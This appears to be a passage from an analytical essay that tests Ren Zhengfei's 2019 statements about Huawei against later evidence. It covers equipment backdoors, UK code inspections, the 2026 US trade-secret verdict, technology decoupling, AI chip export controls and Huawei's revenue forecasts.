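In June Ren told Tian that "we don't have any backdoors at all" and offered to sign a no-backdoor and no-spy agreement with any country. According to Huawei's transcript, he said that some governments wanted every supplier to sign, which made agreement harder, and suggested that they sign with Huawei first as an example to the rest. Tian asked which governments he meant, but Ren didn't name them.

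In October Ren gave two more reasons to believe him. The first was that senior Chinese officials had said no Chinese law requires companies to install backdoors. The second was that if anyone found one, Huawei's employees would run away and leave him to repay tens of billions in bank loans. The second reason is stronger, since Huawei did have a great deal to lose, but it is less reassuring if a government that Huawei cannot refuse orders the backdoor. When a journalist from the Danish broadcaster DR asked whether he could say no to Beijing, Ren repeated what the officials had said about the law.

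An agreement would help if it came with inspections and penalties. By itself it would be weak evidence that a supplier was honest, because one that meant to cheat would sign just as readily.

In Britain, a centre in Banbury had examined Huawei's equipment and source code since 2010. Huawei paid for the centre, and British officials oversaw it. Ren said in September that such tests had "proven that there are no problems", then added that the British had found some issues, which Huawei would fix. The centre's oversight board had been much harsher in its report that March, which described serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering and could offer only limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term risks. British security officials did not think the Chinese state had caused the defects.

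Ren was right that the testers had reported no deliberate wrongdoing, but he made the software sound better than they had found it. Zhang was also too optimistic when he said that people who know enough about 5G generally trust Huawei. The British inspectors, who knew its code better than almost any other outsiders, found defects in it. Their findings gave buyers some of the predictability Kaplan wanted, since an intruder can exploit an ordinary defect just as he can a planted one. But testing a company's present software cannot predict what the company will later do under orders. Britain decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by the end of 2027, after new American restrictions meant that the company would have to change its chips and the inspectors could no longer vouch for the result.

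Ren preferred to compare Huawei with a company that makes pipes or trucks. In October he said that a truck's driver, not its manufacturer, decides what it carries, and that carriers likewise control the data on their networks. The comparison leaves out the software updates that suppliers of network equipment keep sending after the sale. Ren had also said in June that engineers could maintain networks remotely. Anyone who can change the software remotely has more control than a truck maker usually does.

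### Blockchain or law

Gilder thought technology could settle the whole dispute. In June he argued that the internet's architecture was "catastrophically insecure" and that Huawei should rebuild it on blockchain, with cryptographic signatures on software so that nobody could tamper with it. Huawei might then sell its products in the United States again.

A blockchain stores records in blocks, each of which contains a short code calculated from the previous block. Altering an old record changes its block's code and breaks the link to the next block, and the many computers that hold copies can detect the mismatch. If Huawei recorded each approved version of its software on a blockchain, a carrier could check that its base stations were running the version that inspectors had examined. An ordinary public log would allow the same check.

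The method cannot show whether the approved software is malicious. A signature proves who issued a program and that nobody has altered it since, but this dispute is about whether to trust the issuer. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian spies had planted a backdoor in updates from SolarWinds, an American software company. The updates carried the company's valid signature, and about 18,000 customers installed them.

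Ren's objection in November, that quantum computers might quickly break blockchain, is partly right. A large enough quantum computer could forge the signatures that most blockchains use, but it would do much less damage to the codes that link the blocks. In 2024 the American standards agency NIST published signature methods designed to resist such machines.

He then argued that security must ultimately rest on law. Counterfeit banknotes don't circulate widely, he said, because the police trace them and imprison the counterfeiters. This is a better answer than Gilder's because it covers people's conduct as well as the strength of codes. But the police can trace a counterfeiter only because banknotes have features that expose a fake, and they can arrest only people within their reach. A foreign court can fine Huawei for installing a backdoor, but it can do little to a Chinese intelligence service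 that ordered one.

### The theft allegations and the verdict of 2026

In June 2019, Ren asked how countries under the rule of law could make judgments "without even holding trials". American courts did try Huawei on other charges. Later in the same session, Ren called the accusations of stealing trade secrets groundless. He added that the company had followed all relevant ethical standards from the beginning and that he had faith in the fairness of the American legal system.

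In February 2020, the US Department of Justice filed a *Superseding Indictment* (2020) in a federal court in New York, naming Huawei, several affiliates and Ren's daughter Meng. The trial began in September 2026. On 24 November, the jury convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts, including conspiracy to steal trade secrets and defrauding banks, according to the Associated Press report *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026). The jury also convicted three affiliates (Frank, 2026, *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*).

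Prosecutors told the jury about routers that contained source code copied from the American company Cisco, and about a worker who took a robotic arm from a competitor's laboratory so that Huawei could photograph and measure it. Someone working for Huawei had also slipped into a rival's booth at a Chicago trade show to photograph circuits. Huawei's lawyer, Brian Heberlig, called these isolated episodes among more than 200,000 employees and said that much of the supposedly stolen material was already public.

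The jurors acquitted Huawei of conspiracy to obstruct justice and of racketeering conspiracy, the most serious charge, in which prosecutors portrayed it as a criminal enterprise. Heberlig said the company would appeal its conviction on other charges. The court is due to sentence Huawei in September 2027, and the penalties could run to billions of dollars.

Huawei welcomed the racketeering acquittal and rejected the remaining charges. In a statement reproduced in Chinese by 超角度 (2026) in *华为声明：对RICO指控无罪裁决表示欢迎，相信剩余指控同样缺乏依据*, the company called the five trade-secret disputes civil matters that the parties had settled over the previous twenty years. It added that no court had ever ordered it to pay damages for stealing trade secrets. That claim is carefully worded, because a Seattle jury found in 2017 that Huawei had misappropriated trade secrets about T-Mobile's testing robot but awarded damages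 only for breach of contract.

Ren's denial in June 2019 looks too sweeping even by his own side's account. He had claimed that Huawei's ethics were sound from the beginning, but Heberlig acknowledged that lines of Cisco's code had turned up in its software more than two decades earlier. Heberlig said the company had recalled the routers it had sold in the United States and afterwards built a culture of compliance.

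None of the counts in these reports concerns a backdoor, and taking a competitor's designs is a different offence from spying on a customer. The verdict therefore does not directly address Ren's main security claim. But the jury also found that Huawei had deceived banks about its business in Iran. Unless an appeal overturns that finding, a government has less reason to accept a no-backdoor agreement on the company's word alone.

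## Whether American and Chinese technology can be separated

In June 2019 Ren said that decoupling, the separation of the American and Chinese technology industries, was in nobody's interests and that both sides would suffer. He went further in September on stage with Tan, where he called a world of two camps unlikely and, a few minutes later, called decoupling impossible in the age of the internet. In Huawei's *Ren Zhengfei's Interview with Fortune*, from the same month, he said only that he did not want to see globalization break up over Huawei. In November he said there was "no way to split up the global digital economy".

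These claims need different evidence, because a separation can do great harm and still happen. Ren also weakened the boldest claim while defending it. When Tan asked whether he was sure, Ren said the two sides would eventually "form parallel ecosystems", some on a higher level than others but with no fundamental differences. Parallel ecosystems were roughly what people meant by decoupling in 2019.

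### Snow water and wells

Ren's argument was mainly economic. According to Huawei's June transcript, he said a country in the industrial era could make sewing machines and tractors entirely by itself, but no country can make anything alone in the information era. He compared the world to a river with the United States upstream, and said that if the water stops flowing, the lower reaches dry up and then the upper ones do too. The comparison fits businesses better than real rivers, because a company without customers cannot pay its engineers.

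In September Ren changed his comparison from a river to melting snow in the Himalayas. He said cutting off technology was like damming the meltwater, which kills the crops at the foot of the mountain and gains nothing for the people at the top. But the farmers below can dig wells, and a country that cannot buy from one supplier will find another. In November he used the comparison again, this time with Everest, and urged Japan and Germany to take America's place in the supply chain. He was less sure that China could, because so much of its industry made low-value goods.

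Huawei's progress in replacing American components undermines Ren's claim that decoupling is impossible. He said in November that the company had basically finished moving to products without them. He still wanted to use American technology, and called self-reliance "just a short-term measure, not a long-term policy". This is a case for separation being expensive, not impossible. Cochrane argued more plainly in September that because companies spend billions developing a technology and recover the money through large sales, a divided market means higher prices.

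Ren's example of the expense was mobile standards. The world had three for 3G and two for 4G, and he said the differences had slowed development. One of the 3G standards was China's own, which Beijing promoted partly to reduce its dependence on foreign patents. Kaplan thought the problem could be overcome, since manufacturers had eventually made chips that worked with several standards. He also warned that the United States and China could adopt the same 5G standard and still divide over trade. That is close to what happened, since both countries use the same standard but American regulators stopped approving new Huawei equipment for sale in November 2022.

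### A mistake or a strategy

In June Negroponte noted that President Trump had offered to reconsider Huawei's case as part of a trade deal, and concluded that the dispute could not be about national security. But the offer may only have meant that Trump was willing to bargain over a real security concern. The Los Angeles Times reported in early 2019 that the White House had reached a rare consensus with its intelligence agencies.

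Negroponte also called the restrictions Huawei's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 pushed the United States into new research. Gilder thought America would suffer most from decoupling. He said the country had no lead in chips that it could use to coerce China, since Taiwan was ahead and Intel was struggling to make seven-nanometre chips.

Ren was right about Taiwan but wrong about the pressure America could apply. TSMC uses American equipment and software. In May 2020 the Commerce Department barred foreign factories that relied on these tools from making chips to Huawei's designs without a licence, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September.

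Mahbubani saw a strategy in what the Americans considered a blunder. In Huawei's November transcript, he says some policymakers in Washington believed that if the two economies separated, the stronger American one would keep growing and China's would decline. He doubted this would work because China's output, adjusted for price differences between the countries, had grown from a tenth of America's in 1980 to surpass it, and he could not imagine the Entity List stopping that growth. He also thought the policy gave up American leverage, since China would have something to lose if it depended on American technology. He called Google "an American Trojan horse" that Huawei had offered to put in its own phones.

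That remark supports the opposing argument. If American software in a Chinese phone gives Washington influence, Chinese equipment in an American network may give Beijing influence too. A government also gains little from leverage it will never use, but each use encourages the other country to look for substitutes.

The American government's case was stronger than anyone on stage acknowledged. Officials explained it most fully in October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted sales to all of China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. The department said China used such technology to develop weapons, make military decisions faster and more accurate, and abuse human rights. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had argued that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that America should keep as large a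 lead as possible.

On this view the policy is worth the lost sales, and it can succeed by slowing China down without stopping it. Ren's image of snow water leaves out the military problem, because snow water can't be used to design missiles, as chips can. But the controls also affect hospitals and mines, because their software runs on the same chips as military software.

### Papers and machines

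Ren said decoupling was impossible because research is public. If American professors hid their papers in a fridge, he said, American engineers could not use them either. He added that even if Chinese engineers saw a paper three years late, they could catch up by working fast. Huawei, for example, built part of its 5G technology on a paper about error-correcting codes by Erdal Arikan, a Turkish professor, while American engineers worked from one that Arikan's former teacher had published in the 1960s. The 5G standard uses both methods.

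However, engineers can read how something works and still be decades away from building it. The most advanced chips require machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Physicists have published research on the method since the 1980s, but only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines. The Dutch government has not let it ship them to China. Epoch AI judged in *Huawei's roadmap to 2031* (2026) that China would probably not have its own machines until after 2030. In the meantime, SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC does.

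Whether the two ecosystems differ "fundamentally" therefore depends on what they are used for. They rely on the same physics and much of the same mathematics, as Ren expected, but differ greatly in how much computing power they can supply, which was the sharpest point of disagreement in September.

### Data or computing power

Tan asked the September panel who would win if the world split. Cochrane said China and its customers would, because Americans were less than 4 per cent of the world's population. Americans were actually slightly over 4 per cent, and they produced about a quarter of the world's economic output, which matters more than population to anyone selling technology.

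Kaplan rejected the idea of an AI race. AI consisted of programs and data, he said, and everybody was going to have the programs. The data was mostly useful where people had collected it. AT&T could do nothing with China Unicom's records, and software trained on Chinese faces might work badly on American ones. He compared AI to films, saying that nobody in Hollywood feared a Chinese takeover. He also said that a country could not contain AI as it could nuclear energy. In the 1980s a Japanese computing project had frightened Washington into starting its own, and he thought both countries had wasted their money.

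Zhang agreed that data was most valuable in its own region, but thought computing power was the more urgent problem. Zhang said developers needed only useful data, such as examples that specialists had corrected or labelled, and that AI would become as common as electricity only after extraordinary advances in computing. This view suited Huawei, which sells computing equipment, and the company has kept to it. China Economic Review's *Huawei unveils three-year AI chip roadmap* quotes Eric Xu calling computing power "the core of AI" in 2025.

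Zhang was closer to the truth. Large language models learn from text in many languages, which means much of their data is not local, and the amount of computing a developer can afford has mattered enormously. Kaplan was right that the programs would spread. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) puts the best downloadable model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best public American ones.

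Chinese developers achieved this partly with American chips, which they could rent in data centres abroad. On 16 November 2026 the United States moved to restrict such remote access, according to *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on Trump* (Stan, 2026). The rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, Morrison Foerster, November 2026).

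It is too early to measure the effect. But *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If the sources are right, Moonshot depends on more than programs and local data.

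According to Huawei's transcript, Ren said in September that he hoped the company would not be "added to the Entity List again in the AI era" and thought it unlikely, because AI was based on software. Later in the same session he said that AI needs tens of thousands of powerful computers. This weakens his earlier argument, because computers are easier to embargo than software: a government can control what leaves a factory. Three weeks later Ren told Nordic journalists that Huawei was slightly behind American companies in "intelligent computing".

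Washington never took Huawei off its list of restricted companies. In May 2025 the Commerce Department also targeted Huawei's AI business, warning companies that using its Ascend chips could break American export rules.

### Sales forecasts and the 5G offer

Ren's forecasts for Huawei's sales are one test of how well a company can cope when it is cut off from American suppliers. In June 2019 he said revenue would be about $30 billion below plan. He expected about $100 billion in both 2019 and 2020, and said growth might return in 2021. Catherine Chen remarked on stage that his numbers "may not necessarily be the same every time". By September the expected shortfall had shrunk to $10 billion. Ren said then that the company had never predicted less revenue than the year before, but his June forecast was slightly below the $105 billion of 2018.

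Huawei's annual reports show revenue of about $123 billion in 2019 and $137 billion in 2020, far more than Ren had forecast in June 2019. The 2019 figure was close to the $125 billion he had predicted that January, before the listing. Revenue fell by 29 per cent in 2021, the year in which he had expected a recovery, to about $100 billion. It barely grew in 2022. By 2024 it had reached about $118 billion, still less than in 2020.

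Ren was too gloomy at first and then too hopeful, largely because he treated the restrictions of 2019 as the full extent of the danger. In November 2019 he suggested that everyone meet again a year later to see whether Huawei was "truly robust". Huawei would have passed that test, but by November 2020 TSMC had stopped making its chips, and that month Huawei sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand. Ren was right that blocked buyers find substitutes, but a determined government can then block those too.

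Ren said in 2023 that Huawei had replaced 13,000 components with Chinese ones and redesigned 4,000 circuit boards. That August it released a phone with an advanced chip made in China. Fortune (2024) called this an unlikely comeback, but noted that Ren was still unsure in October 2024 whether the company was past its troubles.

In September 2019 Ren offered to license Huawei's 5G technology exclusively to one American company, but no deal followed. The licence would have covered Huawei's patents, source code, hardware designs and production methods, as well as its chip designs if the buyer wanted them. Ren said America had no 5G technology of its own. In fact the American chip company Qualcomm held many 5G patents, but the country lacked a large maker of base stations. Ren wanted the money and a rival that would keep his 190,000 employees alert, because "sheep become stronger when they are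 chased by wolves".

Kaplan saw no reason for Ren to give away his business. By November Ren had spoken only to intermediaries, and no American company ever announced a deal. The offer was better than it sounded, because a buyer with the source code could have written its own updates instead of trusting Huawei's. But the buyer would have needed years to learn the code while competing with Huawei, and American carriers could already buy from Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung.

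### Thanks to Trump

In an October 2026 interview with the *New York Times*, published on 26 November, Ren said of Trump, "Pass on our thanks to him." Stan reports that Huawei executives call a gilded hallway at headquarters the Trump Corridor. Ren said the American campaign had made Huawei "a company of our own country", and predicted that China would eventually overtake the United States in chips. Xu had also credited the restrictions with strengthening China's chip industry (Udinmwen 2026, *Huawei executive credits bans for accelerating domestic chip independence*).

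In September 2019 Ren said he would buy American components even if that meant making fewer of Huawei's own, and that his long-term ideal was to become "an integral part of the world". The measure he called short-term has now lasted seven years. But self-reliance was not a new idea for him. Phenomenal World (2025) reports that he once told Jiang Zemin, then China's president, that a country without its own telephone switches was like one without an army. In 2019 he had customers in 170 countries to reassure, so he had good reason to sound more like a globalist.

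Trump probably deserves only part of the credit. Huawei set up its chip design company in 2004, and Ren told the Nordic journalists in 2019 that it had been preparing for years to use its own chips. But the restrictions gave Chinese firms a reason to buy from one another. ITIF's *Backfire* (2025), a report from an American think tank partly funded by technology companies, argues that the controls sped up Huawei's innovation and hurt American suppliers, and that policymakers underestimated Beijing's support for the company. Mahbubani had predicted that support when he said China would not let Huawei collapse.

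Ren's warning that American suppliers would suffer without Chinese customers has proved less accurate. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a "failure" that had cost American companies billions in sales, according to Fortune (2025). Five months later, Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion. Demand elsewhere had more than made up for the customers it lost in China.

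Huawei is also much further behind than Ren's thanks suggest. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, and that Huawei's chips will have on average about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's. Huawei's output would be equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Even Huawei's best chip has about half the computing power of one H100.

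Ren had played down this gap in a June 2025 interview with the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. In the English text, published by Global Times as *The more open the country, the more it will drive our progress* (2025), he said that Huawei's single chips were a generation behind America's but that there was "no need to worry about the chip issue", because many chips working together could match the best results. Huawei is good at linking chips, and one of its systems links 384 where Nvidia's comparable one links 72. But a company that needs five chips to do the work of one uses up its supply sooner.

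He also said that software "cannot be choked", since it consists of mathematics and code. Epoch AI, in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, described the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. Embargoes did not cause these problems, and better engineering can fix them, but until then they give Chinese developers a reason to prefer Nvidia.

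Some of Huawei's technology has relied on foreign parts. When investigators took apart the Ascend 910C, its leading AI chip of 2025, they found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI believes that Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled such parts, and that the stock will run out in 2026. The scarcest part is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of chips that feed data to the processor. If Huawei has only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

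Huawei's long-term plan is to stack layers of circuits, since it cannot shrink them as far as TSMC can. In July 2026, Ren called this approach crucial to the company's survival, according to *Huawei's Tau Scaling Law* (Cao, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Huawei's head of chips, He Tingbo, promised 1.4-nanometre-class chips by 2031. But the first Ascend chip built this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia plans to stack its own circuits. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three or four years until at least 2030. Ren's prediction of overtaking the United States may still prove right, because he gave no date for it.
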